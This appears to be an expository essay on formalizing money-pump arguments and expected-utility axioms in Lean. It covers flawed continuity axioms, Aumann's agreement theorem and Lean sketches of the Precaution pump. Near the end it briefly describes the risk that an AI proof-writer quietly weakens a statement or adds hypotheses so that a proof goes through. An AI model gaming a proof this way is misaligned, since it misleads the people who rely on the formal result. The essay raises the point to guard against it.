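The money-pump debate mostly uses a version of independence that concerns only strict preference. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li 2025), a Lean 4 formalization, uses an intermediate version, with one clause for strict preference and another for indifference. The table shows what each version requires of two mixtures, given how the agent ranks the original pair. The first row is the weak version that Gustafsson's money pumps support without assuming completeness.

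| Version | If X ≻ Y | If X ∼ Y | If X ∥ Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversals | The mixtures may not rank the other way | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strict form | Strict preference remains | No requirement | No requirement |
| Li's two clauses | Strict preference remains | Indifference remains | No requirement |
| Isabelle equivalence | Strict preference remains | Indifference remains | The gap remains |

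For complete, transitive and continuous preferences, the last three versions are equivalent, because the strict form implies an expected-utility representation, and any preferences with such a representation satisfy the other two versions. Without completeness, the three are not all equivalent.

Suppose another musician has no preference between an orchestra job and a law job when either is certain. But if two gambles have the same nonzero chance of unemployment, she prefers the one with the greater chance of the orchestra job. She doesn't rank any other gambles. Her preferences are transitive. They also satisfy the strict form and both of Li's clauses, because mixing the same thing into two gambles never removes a chance of unemployment. But the Isabelle axiom forbids her preferences, because she prefers a 99% chance of the orchestra job to a 99% chance of the law job, with unemployment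 otherwise, and does not prefer the orchestra job to the law job when either is certain. The money pumps that still work without completeness don't rule out her preferences, because none of her preferences reverses.

Li proves that the two clauses are equivalent to the single equivalence used in Isabelle. The proof considers three cases: p ≻ q, q ≻ p and p ∼ q. These cover every possibility only if preferences are complete. The musician's preferences are incomplete and fall into a fourth case, where none of the three relations holds.

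The Isabelle continuity axiom is also more demanding than the one used in the debate. Suppose the clarinettist, who prefers one gamble to another only if its expected scores for music and money are both higher, can get jobs at (10, 10), (4, 6) and (0, 0). She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. The Isabelle axiom then requires her to be indifferent between the middle job and some gamble on the other two. She never is, because every such gamble has the same expected score for music as for money. The usual axiom requires only that she prefer some gamble on the best and worst jobs to the middle job, and the middle job to some other such gamble. She meets this requirement, since a 90% chance of the best job has expected scores of (9, 9) and a 10% chance has expected scores of (1, 1). Deleting completeness from the Isabelle theorem would therefore not be enough to make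 it apply to her.

### A continuity axiom that forbids wanting anything

Li's lotteries are also functions on a finite, non-empty set of outcomes, with non-negative values that add up to one. The main theorem is that preferences satisfying the axioms have a utility function, and it does not include the converse. A second theorem is that any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only in scale and zero point, as when we doubled the cautious agent's utilities and added ten.

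The trouble is in the continuity axiom. As printed, it applies whenever p ≿ q, q ≿ r and p ≻ r, and it requires α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that

αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r

The axiom allows p and q to be the same lottery. If an agent prefers £100 to nothing, p and q can both be £100 and r can be nothing. The axiom then requires the agent to prefer some gamble between £100 and nothing over a certain £100. But independence implies that every such gamble is worse than the £100, as Li proves in a lemma. The same conflict arises for any strict preference, so only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy all the axioms. A constant utility function represents that agent's preferences.

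Li's theorem is true and its Lean proof is valid, but the theorem doesn't apply to Li's example of a traveler who prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to a remote village. Li presents the formalization as a foundation for work on AI alignment, among other things, and it can't serve as one in this form. An easy fix is to restrict the axiom to cases where p ≻ q and q ≻ r, as in the usual version.

A mistake like this could not have gone unnoticed in the Isabelle theorem, because the theorem is an equivalence. Proving it also requires deriving the axioms from the expected-utility formula, and Li's continuity axiom does not follow from that formula.

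### What a clean axiom report leaves out

Later work by Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, deals with additive representations. These value an option that has several coordinates, such as a job scored on music and money, by adding up one number for each coordinate. Expected utility has this form when the coordinates are states of the world, since it adds up one term for each state.

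The theorem they wanted, by the economist Peter Wakker, has a very long proof. When they had not formalized a step, they made it a named hypothesis of the theorem that uses it. For example, one of their results about average utility assumes that certain axioms are enough to produce a representation, a hypothesis they named "AverageUtilityHardDirection". Their version of Wakker's theorem also assumes the difficult construction.

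Lean's command for listing axioms doesn't show such hypotheses. For every theorem that Li and colleagues audited, it lists only Lean's three standard axioms. They explain that this rules out hidden global axioms but does not mean the theorem assumes nothing. Someone could take "every agent that avoids dominated strategies maximizes expected utility" as a hypothesis and derive the same sentence from it, and the command would still list no extra axioms. A reader therefore has to check both the list of axioms and the hypotheses in the theorem's statement.

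Checking the list of axioms is easy to automate. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, a 2026 conference paper, tests each of its 56 declarations by comparing the axioms the declaration uses with a recorded list. Reading the hypotheses is harder, as the central result of Li and colleagues shows.

They report that the whole construction comes down to one structural assumption, which the basic axioms of additive measurement do not supply. They call it a cross-pair form of double cancellation. In its ordinary form, with two coordinates, double cancellation is the following condition:

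If (a, y) ≿ (b, x) and (b, z) ≿ (c, y), then (a, z) ≿ (c, x).

Any additive representation guarantees this. If f and g are the value functions for the two coordinates, the premises become f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x) and f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y). Adding them and cancelling f(b) and g(y) gives f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x).

Li and colleagues give a model to show that the basic axioms don't imply their cross-pair condition. The model satisfies those axioms and, they state, violates the condition. But it consists of pairs of real numbers ranked by their sum, so it is additive and satisfies ordinary double cancellation. Their argument concerns sequences of equally valuable steps, which measure utility the way the marks on a ruler measure length. In the model, each such sequence has evenly spaced terms, like 0, 1, 2, 3, with gaps between them. This shows that the axioms don't guarantee a sequence fine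 enough to reach every interval. It doesn't show that they fail to guarantee ordinary double cancellation, though a reader of the abstract might easily conclude that it does.

Li and colleagues prove other results unconditionally. One is that a ranking with no top, no bottom and no jumps has a continuous utility function if some countable set of options includes an option ranked between any two that differ in rank. The lives-first agent's ranking, which no real-valued utility function can represent, has no such countable set.

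### Dutch books and arbitrage

None of these proofs contains a decision tree or a losing trade. Li mentions money pumps to explain why transitivity is reasonable, but they play no part in the theorem. When Parsert and Kaliszyk surveyed related work in 2018, they listed formal proofs about voting, stable matching, Nash equilibria and financial pricing. They listed none of money-pump arguments, Dutch book theorems, Savage's theorem or Wald's theorem. Others may well have formalized some of these since.

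*The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* (2026) formalizes a close relative of the Dutch book theorem. It concerns arbitrage, a set of trades that costs nothing, cannot lose money and might make some. Ignoring interest, a market with finitely many states has no arbitrage if and only if some assignment of positive probabilities to the states makes every price equal to the expected payoff. The prices set by the bookmaker who sold tickets on rain and a cancelled match did not fit any assignment of probabilities.

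An arbitrage is slightly easier to find than a Dutch book because it doesn't have to win in every state. Suppose a bookmaker gives away tickets that pay $1 if it snows. A customer who takes one can't lose and wins if it snows, so this is an arbitrage. It isn't a Dutch book, because the bookmaker loses nothing if it doesn't snow. The price of zero is consistent with assigning snow a probability of zero. Requiring probabilities to be positive rules out such gifts, just as positive weights on every state rule out dominated policies in Wald's theorem.

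However, the theorem derives probabilities from consistent prices and has no bearing on whether an agent must be able to compare an orchestra job with a law job.

### The gap in Aumann's theorem

Formalizing a familiar argument can also reveal assumptions that its readers no longer notice. In *Agreeing to disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

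Formally, each person's information divides the possible states into cells of states that the person can't tell apart. Aumann counts an event as common knowledge if it holds throughout the smallest set of states that contains the actual state and doesn't split anyone's cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives a proof that this definition is equivalent to everyone knowing that the event holds, everyone knowing that everyone knows this, and so on without end.

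Call the people Alice and Bob, the event E and the block C. In outline, the proof goes as follows.

1. Alice's probability for E is common knowledge, so it is the same number, a, in every one of her cells inside C.
2. Those cells make up C, so her probability for E given C is an average of numbers that all equal a. It is therefore a.
3. By the same reasoning, Bob's probability for E given C is his current probability, b.
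4. They started with the same probabilities, so they assign the same probability to E given C. Hence a = b.

In 2026 the company Axiom Math ran the theorem through its formal verification system, which flagged a gap. Fortune's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) described the gap as "an assumption Aumann stated but never actually proved". The economist Scott Kominers, who worked on the project, told Fortune that his colleagues were not surprised by the assumption and supposed Aumann knew it.

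The theorem still holds, so "broken" is too strong. The repository for Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains a finished Lean formalization. The company's AI prover produced a first version, which people then cleaned up by hand. The repository also contains a variant in which the agents believe things with at least some minimum probability instead of knowing them.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson heard a talk about the Lean proof at a workshop for the theorem's anniversary. In the comments under *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, he asked what anyone had learned from the proof, since people had known for half a century that the theorem requires a common prior. A reader answered that the Lean version needs only a weaker assumption, that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to E given C. The outline above supports this, because it uses the common prior only in step 4. The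 theorem would still hold for E if Alice and Bob disagreed about everything else.

Step 2 also assumes that C has positive probability, since otherwise Alice can't average over her cells in the usual way. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, give an example with four states, a, b, c and d, in which both people are initially certain of d. The actual state is b. Alice learns that the state is b or c, and becomes certain of b. Bob learns that it is a, b or c, and becomes certain of c. Their common prior gave a, b and c probability zero, so it didn't constrain what they should believe after learning this. Alice now gives b probability one and Bob gives it probability zero, and each is certain of the other's opinion, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. Yang and Brandenburger restore agreement under conditions that include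 a local substitute for the common prior. It requires the two to have the same probabilities given the smallest event containing the actual state that could serve as information for either of them.

They did this without a proof assistant, and so did *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, a philosophical paper that objects to four other assumptions behind the theorem. It argues that the usual reasons for these assumptions show at most that they hold in the actual state, while the proof needs them to hold in every state of the model. If they hold only in the actual state, agreement no longer follows.

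So there is little evidence that Lean revealed something nobody could have seen without it. Formalizing the proof did force someone to write down every assumption it uses. Gustafsson's argument for completeness, which states one of its assumptions only in a footnote, could benefit in the same way.

### Cheap proofs and unread statements

AI systems have made this kind of work far cheaper. *EconCSLib* (Garg 2026) describes a Lean library for research in economics and computation. A language model wrote the entire library under Garg's supervision. By June 2026 the library held complete formalizations of 11 papers and partial ones of three more. The computing, including work on several unfinished papers, would have cost about $16,000 at list prices, but a free subscription covered it. Formalizing a single paper used most of a week's allowance on a plan that costs $200 a month.

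The library's successor, *Applied Modeling Lib*, has 38 complete papers and about 2.4 million lines of Lean. In October, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents wrote the formal proof's 43 million lines in 24 days. Gustafsson's argument against the clarinettist takes up a few pages, so the effort of formalizing it is no longer a reason to leave it unchecked.

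Checking the statements is still slow. Garg's 11 complete papers contain 203 definitions and results that a person should compare with the originals, and by June people had reviewed ten of them. For now, one language model translates the Lean statements back into ordinary mathematics, and another compares the translation with the paper. The second model rated 200 of the 203 as matching, but Garg warns that the two models may make the same mistakes. Garg also admits being unable to tell at a glance whether the library's Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing under uncertainty, is the right one. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, another collection of AI-written formalizations, also carries a warning that people still need to verify the statements.

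The proofs themselves have revealed only small errors so far. A bound in one paper appears to be missing a factor of two, and a strict inequality in another holds only if certain probabilities are neither 0 nor 1. Errors can be more serious where nobody has used Lean. Xena reports that three papers from OpenAI's October release, none of which came with Lean code, have been retracted because of a sign error.

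Testing Li's continuity axiom on an ordinary agent, such as one that prefers £100 to nothing, exposes the problem. Comparing the code with the paper would not have exposed it, because the Lean code matches the printed axiom exactly. Li and colleagues later found a similar mistake of their own. One of their definitions required the difference in value between two fixed reference options to equal any other difference one might name. The definition failed in their simple model of pairs of numbers, so they changed it to let the reference options vary.

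## How would one state a money-pump argument for a proof assistant?

The Precaution pump is a good first example because it has only four choices and five possible outcomes but raises most of the disputed points about completeness. Researchers have already formalized small agents in Lean. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper on programs that can read one another's source code, defines nine of these programs and proves how each pair behaves. Its pipeline for turning strategies described in ordinary language into checked theorems reproved 40 of the 45 results automatically.

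The clarinettist's case is harder to formalize, because philosophers disagree about which choice rules she may use. The definitions should therefore cover all the disputed rules, and the premises should state which ones she may use. The code in this section is an uncompiled sketch of how that might look in Lean.

### Trees, rules and losses

```
-- Illustration only; not compiled.
inductive Tree (O : Type)
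  | stop   (x : O)          -- no more choices; the agent gets x
  | choose (s t : Tree O)   -- the agent takes branch s or branch t

-- R past s t: having turned down the branches in past,
-- the agent may take s rather than t.
def Rule (O : Type) := List (Tree O) → Tree O → Tree O → Prop

-- Ends R past T x: an agent that follows R through T may end with x.
inductive Ends (R : Rule O) : List (Tree O) → Tree O → O → Prop
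  | stop  : Ends R past (stop x) x
  | left  : R past s t → Ends R (t :: past) s x → Ends R past (choose s t) x
  | right : R past t s → Ends R (s :: past) t x → Ends R past (choose s t) x
```

O is the collection of outcomes, and Prop is Lean's type of statements. A rule takes three arguments (the list of branches the agent has turned down, a branch s, and its alternative t) and returns the statement that the agent may take s. A rule may allow both branches. The expression `t :: past` adds t to the list, and `[]` is the empty list.

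Petersen uses an older definition from Hammond, in which a tree has eight components, including a set of nodes, a function that gives each node's successors, and the states still possible at each node. That definition handles chance events, which the one above leaves out, but it needs a separate guarantee that the successors never form a cycle. An inductive tree in Lean is built up from its endpoints, so it can't contain a cycle or an infinite path.

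The restriction to finite trees matters because it excludes cases like one Gustafsson describes, an endless series of offers that each add money to A. An agent that accepts them all must return the money and pay a fee, and an agent that stops at any point would have been richer if it had stopped one step later. So every agent that prefers more money to less ends with something worse than another available outcome. Gustafsson concludes that missing a sure gain shouldn't count as exploitation.

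Two more definitions use a strict preference x ≻ y on outcomes:

```
def Separable (R : Rule O) := ∀ past s t, R past s t ↔ R [] s t

def Exploited (R : Rule O) (T : Tree O) :=
  ∃ x y, Ends R [] T x ∧ y ∈ outcomes T ∧ y ≻ x
```

A rule is separable if its verdict doesn't depend on what the agent has turned down. A tree exploits a rule if an agent following the rule may end with something worse than another outcome in the tree.

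Gustafsson's definition of exploitation is narrower, because it requires the agent to end up with a souring of what it would have had by walking away from every offer. Even an agent with cyclic preferences can avoid this by always walking away, so a theorem that some rule avoids exploitation would be trivial unless it also required the rule to respect the agent's preferences. Paying in the Precaution pump is a loss under either definition, because walking away gives the clarinettist A and paying gives her A−.

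### Two theorems about one tree

Lean doesn't accept names like A−, so A₁ stands for job A minus one fee, A₂ for job A minus two fees, and B₁ for job B minus one fee.

```
def node4 := choose (stop A)  (stop B₁)
def node3 := choose (stop B)  node4
def node2 := choose (stop A₂) node3
def pump  := choose (stop A₁) node2
```

The clarinettist prefers A to A₁, A₁ to A₂, A to A₂, and B to B₁, and has no other strict preferences. Besides separability, the argument needs three premises about her rule:

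```
def LeadsTo (R : Rule O) past T x := ∀ z, Ends R past T z ↔ z = x

def NeverStuck (R : Rule O) := ∀ past s t, R past s t ∨ R past t s

def AllowsGaps (R : Rule O) := ∀ s t x y,
  LeadsTo R [t] s x → LeadsTo R [s] t y → ¬ x ≻ y → ¬ y ≻ x → R [] s t

def Cautious (R : Rule O) := ∀ past s t,
  (∃ x y, Ends R (t :: past) s x ∧ Ends R (s :: past) t y ∧ y ≻ x) →
  (¬ ∃ x y, Ends R (t :: past) s x ∧ Ends R (s :: past) t y ∧ x ≻ y) →
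  ¬ R past s t
```

`NeverStuck` requires the rule to allow at least one move at every node. Without it, a rule that allowed no moves would be impossible to exploit, because it would never reach an outcome. `AllowsGaps` requires the rule to allow both branches at the agent's first choice if one leads only to x, the other only to y, and the agent prefers neither.

`Cautious` is Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction. It forbids a branch that might turn out worse than the alternative and couldn't turn out better. So if each branch leads to a single outcome and the agent prefers one of them, a cautious rule never selects the other. `Ends` represents the agent's foresight by counting only the outcomes the rule would allow later.

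With these definitions, both sides of the dispute have a theorem:

```
theorem can_keep : ∃ R, NeverStuck R ∧ AllowsGaps R ∧ Cautious R
    ∧ ¬ Exploited R pump

theorem must_pay (R) : NeverStuck R → AllowsGaps R → Cautious R
    → Separable R → LeadsTo R [] pump A₁
```

One can prove `can_keep` by giving the agent a policy based on unbeaten outcomes. An outcome is unbeaten if the agent prefers no other outcome in the whole tree to it, including those in branches it has turned down. The agent takes a branch only if that branch contains an unbeaten outcome. If neither branch does, which can happen only after a mistake, the agent may make any move that `Cautious` doesn't forbid. In the pump, only A and B are unbeaten, so the clarinettist refuses both payments and ends with A or B, as she does under Thornley's policy.

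This rule also has the other three properties. The agent never gets stuck, because the condition that makes `Cautious` forbid one branch prevents it from forbidding the other. The rule is cautious because, unless the agent has already made a mistake, every move it allows leads only to unbeaten outcomes. It allows gaps because, if it forbids a branch at a first choice, every outcome in that branch is worse than some reachable, unbeaten outcome in the other. There was therefore no gap between the results of the two branches.

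The proof of `must_pay` follows Gustafsson's reasoning back from node 4. By `AllowsGaps`, the agent could take either A or B₁ if that were the first choice she faced, and by separability she may also take either at node 4. `Cautious` then requires her to take B at node 3. `AllowsGaps` and separability permit either move at node 2, and `Cautious` requires her to pay at node 1.

The two camps disagree about node 4. The rule behind `can_keep` lets her take B₁ if A and B₁ are the only options she has ever had, but not if she has already turned down B. Separability rules out this difference. Since the theorems share every other premise, they are compatible, and together they imply that the rule in `can_keep` is not separable.

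`AllowsGaps` covers only first choices because, if it applied after every history, it would directly imply that the clarinettist may take B₁ at node 4, and the proof of `must_pay` would never use separability. A reader might then conclude that the argument doesn't depend on this disputed premise, when the premise about gaps would already include it.

The argument depends more on separability than on caution. Without `Cautious`, nothing forces the agent to pay, but the pump still exploits every separable rule that allows gaps and never gets stuck. If it didn't exploit such a rule, the rule would have to refuse both payments, and it would have to take B at node 3 because B₁ is allowed at node 4. But then the choice at node 2 would be between A₂ and a branch that leads only to B, so the rule would allow A₂ after all. This result depends on the broad definition of exploitation, which counts ending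 with B₁ as a loss.

### The universal claim, refuted and repaired

To state the claim that every unexploitable agent maximizes expected utility, let the outcomes in O be prospects:

```
-- False.
(∃ R, NeverStuck R ∧ ∀ T, ¬ Exploited R T) →
  ∃ u, ∀ X Y, X ≻ Y ↔ expected u Y < expected u X
```

The clarinettist is a counterexample to this claim. If she follows the rule from `can_keep`, no finite tree exploits her, because she always ends with something unbeaten. But no utility function fits her preferences, because she has gaps between B and each of A and A−. The lives-first agent, following the same rule, is another counterexample.

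The claim still fails when the trees include chance events. The clarinettist can follow whichever plan has the highest expected total of music and money, since no other plan beats it on both. The lives-first agent can use backward induction.

One way to repair the claim is to weaken its conclusion. There is a rule that always permits some choice and avoids exploitation in every finite tree if and only if the agent's strict preferences contain no cycle. If there is no cycle, every finite tree has an outcome to which the agent prefers no other, and the agent can aim for it. If there is a cycle, the agent is exploited in a tree whose outcomes are the members of the cycle, because whichever one it gets, it could have had one it prefers. Having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. Even ruling out cycles depends on the broad definition of exploitation. A resolute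 academic who refuses all the dean's offers ends with A and pays nothing, but counts as exploited because he could have had C.

The alternative is to keep the conclusion and add hypotheses until they imply it. Suppose some rule avoids exploitation in every finite tree, with or without chance events. The table lists the other hypotheses needed to prove each axiom.

| Axiom | Hypotheses about the rule | Hypotheses about the preferences |
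|---|---|---|
| Completeness | NeverStuck, AllowsGaps, Cautious, Separable | Every gap survives some souring of each side |
| Transitivity | NeverStuck | Every strict preference survives some souring of the better side; any souring breaks a tie |
| Independence | NeverStuck, Cautious | Every strict preference survives some souring of the better side; souring one prize makes a gamble worse |
| Continuity | None | Continuity itself |

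To prove completeness, suppose the agent has a gap between A and B. The hypothesis about gaps gives a souring A− that still has a gap with B. Applying it again to A− and B gives A−−, and applying it to B and A gives B−. These are the outcomes of the Precaution pump, so by `must_pay` the agent ends with A− although A was available. This contradicts the assumption that nothing exploits the agent. The proof never uses transitivity, which fits Gustafsson's remark that his argument for completeness doesn't rely on the other axioms.

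The proof of transitivity uses small charges to turn any violation into a strict cycle, as with the coffee drinker. The proof of independence uses the dealer's tree. It doesn't use `Separable`, but `Cautious` applies after every history, so it forbids the resolute owner of ticket S from turning down $1 million that she would by then prefer. A resolute gambler therefore has to reject `Cautious`, while the clarinettist can accept it and reject only separability.

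The last step is to apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but the existing proofs don't quite fit. The Isabelle version covers only finite sets of outcomes. The souring hypothesis is that whenever an agent strictly prefers one option to another, it also strictly prefers some soured version of the first. The same must then hold for the soured version, and so on without end. With finitely many outcomes, only an agent with no strict preferences can satisfy this hypothesis, so combining the two results would give a theorem that applies only to such agents. Li's continuity axiom had the same problem.

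The routine solution to this problem is to pick two outcomes that the agent doesn't rank equally and apply the finite theorem to every finite set that contains both. Each set's utilities are scaled so that the worse of the two outcomes gets 0 and the better gets 1. The utilities then agree wherever two sets overlap, so together they define a single function for all prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. Gustafsson suggests a different fix for agents that care only about things that come in whole units, such as cents. These agents need only be willing to accept some chance of a souring. The exploiter then profits only with some probability, but still risks nothing.

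The repaired theorem is true, but it has assumptions that the slogan leaves out. Anyone applying it to AI systems has to argue not only that nobody will exploit the systems, but also that their choice rules will be separable and cautious.

### Choices that a formal statement forces

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) proposes a way to compare Lean code with the text it formalizes. The assessor pairs each hypothesis and conclusion in the text with its counterpart in the code, and marks any phrase in the text that the code depends on but whose meaning is unresolved. The money-pump debate contains several such phrases.

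A formal statement of the argument would have to define "turned down". Under Thornley's policy, an agent never chooses an option worse than one it previously turned down. Suppose the clarinettist in the Dual-Souring pump takes the menu with A and B−. She has turned down a menu that contained B, but nobody offered her B by itself. If only the menu counts as turned down, the policy permits her to take B−, which is worse than B. The policy protects her only if every option inside a rejected branch counts as turned down, as in the `can_keep` rule. Thornley surely intended this, since he claims that the policy defeats every money pump for completeness, but his wording is ambiguous.

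"May" also needs a decision. For Gustafsson, an option can be permitted, irrational or, as on either side of a gap, neither. He calls it irrational when rationality permits the agent not to take it and doesn't permit the agent to take it. With two branches, this becomes:

```
def Irrational past s t := Permitted past t s ∧ ¬ Permitted past s t
```

The relation R in the theorems has to mean "not irrational" throughout the formal version. If a formalizer read it as "permitted" and then added Gustafsson's view that neither side of a gap is permitted, the premises would contradict `AllowsGaps`. No rule would satisfy all the premises, so `must_pay` would be vacuously true. Under the correct reading, `NeverStuck` needs no assumption, because both branches could be irrational only if each were both permitted and not permitted.

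A harder choice concerns the premises about what the agent would have done. In the definitions above, a rule takes no information about the agent's actual later choices, so Future-Choice Independence holds automatically. That makes it impossible to state the view Gustafsson held in 2016, on which moving on is irrational only if the agent later takes A−. A formalization that is meant to test the principle has to be able to express its denial. One way is to add a function f that gives the agent's choice at every node, including the nodes it never reaches:

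```
def FutureIndependent := ∀ f g n m,
  (∀ k, ¬ Later k n → f k = g k) →
  (Irrational f n m ↔ Irrational g n m)

def Decomposes := ∀ f, BadSequence f → Blameless f →
  ∃ n, OnPath f n ∧ Irrational f n (f n)
```

Here `Irrational f n m` means that move m at node n is irrational for an agent whose choices are given by f. `FutureIndependent` is the condition that if two agents differ only in their later choices, the same current moves are irrational for both. `Decomposes` is the Principle of Rational Decomposition, in which `Blameless` means that the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order.

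With these definitions, the derivation for the Single-Souring pump compares two agents, f and g, that both move on at node 1. Then f takes A− and g takes B. `Decomposes` and separability imply that f's mistake is at node 1. `FutureIndependent` then implies that g also makes a mistake there, because g differs from f only later.

No logic of counterfactuals is necessary, because "if she had taken A−" becomes a statement about a second agent. But this translation assumes that the two agents have the same beliefs and preferences before their choices diverge. In a footnote on this assumption, the Fixity of the Macro Past, Gustafsson uses Scott Aaronson's distinction between facts that an outside instrument could in principle detect without significantly disturbing the system and facts about undisturbed quantum states. Aaronson thinks some facts of the second kind might have been different if we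 had acted differently. Facts about beliefs and preferences are of the first kind, so they stay fixed. A formal version would state this as a premise or build it into the definition of `Blameless`.

Assuming `Cautious` directly avoids all of this. It is a condition only on what a rule allows, not on what an agent does, so a formalizer can drop f, `Decomposes` and `FutureIndependent`. It also removes a mismatch between the precaution principle and the pump. Gustafsson's principle applies when the second choice is between two prospects, X− and Y. In the Precaution pump, the alternative to A−− at node 2 is another node, and Lean would reject a node where the principle requires a prospect. Gustafsson avoids this by saying that the choice is "effectively" between A−− and B. A formal version of his backward induction premise would have to let an agent treat a branch that leads to one prospect as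 that prospect.

The shorter proof assumes caution, so it does not show that anyone who accepts Rational Decomposition and Future-Choice Independence is committed to caution. It makes sense to prove `must_pay` from `Cautious` first, and then to derive caution from the other premises in a separate theorem.

`Ends` also assumes that the agent will follow its rule even at nodes it can reach only by breaking that rule, which is more self-trust than Gustafsson needs. To capture his weaker assumption, a formalizer would separate what the agent may do from what it expects to do, and require the two to match only at nodes it can reach without a mistake. The proof would then follow his three-stage argument by contradiction.

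### Checks before anyone trusts the result

Errors in formal statements are common. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. Their programs found 398 defects that Lean could certify, such as statements with counterexamples and theorems with hypotheses that nothing could satisfy. In one problem, a condition meant to identify the smallest period of a sequence was impossible to meet, so anyone could prove the theorem in a line or two.

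To rule this out for `must_pay`, the formalizer should exhibit a rule that satisfies all four premises. The obvious candidate ignores the past and allows every move that `Cautious` doesn't forbid. Lean will accept this definition if the formalizer works out the smaller branches first, even though it looks circular because `Cautious` depends on where the rule leads. The rule ends at A−, as the theorem requires. For the repaired universal claim, an agent who can go into debt without limit and whose utility rises in proportion to money satisfies every hypothesis.

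Next, drop each premise in turn and look for a rule that satisfies the others but doesn't lead only to A−.

| Premise dropped | A rule that satisfies the others | Where it may end in the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | Aim for an unbeaten outcome | A or B |
| AllowsGaps | Rank all jobs by money alone | B |
| Cautious | Reject a branch only if all its possible results are worse than all those of the other | Any of the five outcomes |
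| NeverStuck | Follow the cautious rule, but forbid both moves at node 1 | Nowhere |

All four premises are therefore necessary for this conclusion. The second row also fits Gustafsson's view, because the agent avoids the money pump by choosing as if its preferences were complete. Each countermodel must violate the premise exactly as the theorem states it. The additive model from Li and colleagues does not meet this requirement for ordinary double cancellation, because it satisfies that condition.

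The pump is also small enough to check by brute force. At each of its four nodes, a rule allows one branch, the other or both, which makes 81 combinations. Only five of them never end with a loss, and all five rule out both payments. Only one of the five allows both branches at node 4. It allows only B at node 3 and rules out A−− at node 2, although the only alternative there is B, so it can't be both separable and tolerant of gaps. If a computer search gave a different count, the definitions would contain a mistake.

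An AI system could write most of the proofs, but it needs instructions about what not to change. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbids the model to add hypotheses, weaken the conclusion or choose definitions that make the goal vacuous. If the faithful statement is too hard to prove, the model must mark the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof: "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." For `must_pay`, the main risk would be that the model lets `AllowsGaps` apply after every history, which makes the proof shorter and removes any need for separability. Lean normally warns about an unused hypothesis, and that warning would be the only sign of the change.

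Finally, both sides should confirm that the formal statements match their own claims. Garg's library offers a model, putting each paper's definitions and theorem statements, without proofs, in one short file and showing each beside the original wording and a translation back from Lean. It also records who approved each statement and when. For the Precaution pump, the file would fit on two pages. Gustafsson would have to approve `Separable`, `AllowsGaps` and `Cautious`, and might ask for his narrower definition of exploitation. Thornley would have to approve the rule behind `can_keep`, including what counts as "turned down".

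Gustafsson and Thornley would each also have to say what R means. For Gustafsson, `R past s t` means that taking s is not irrational. For Thornley, who wants to predict what artificial agents will do, it means that the agent might take s. Lean would accept the same proofs under either reading, so the file should state which reading each of them has approved.
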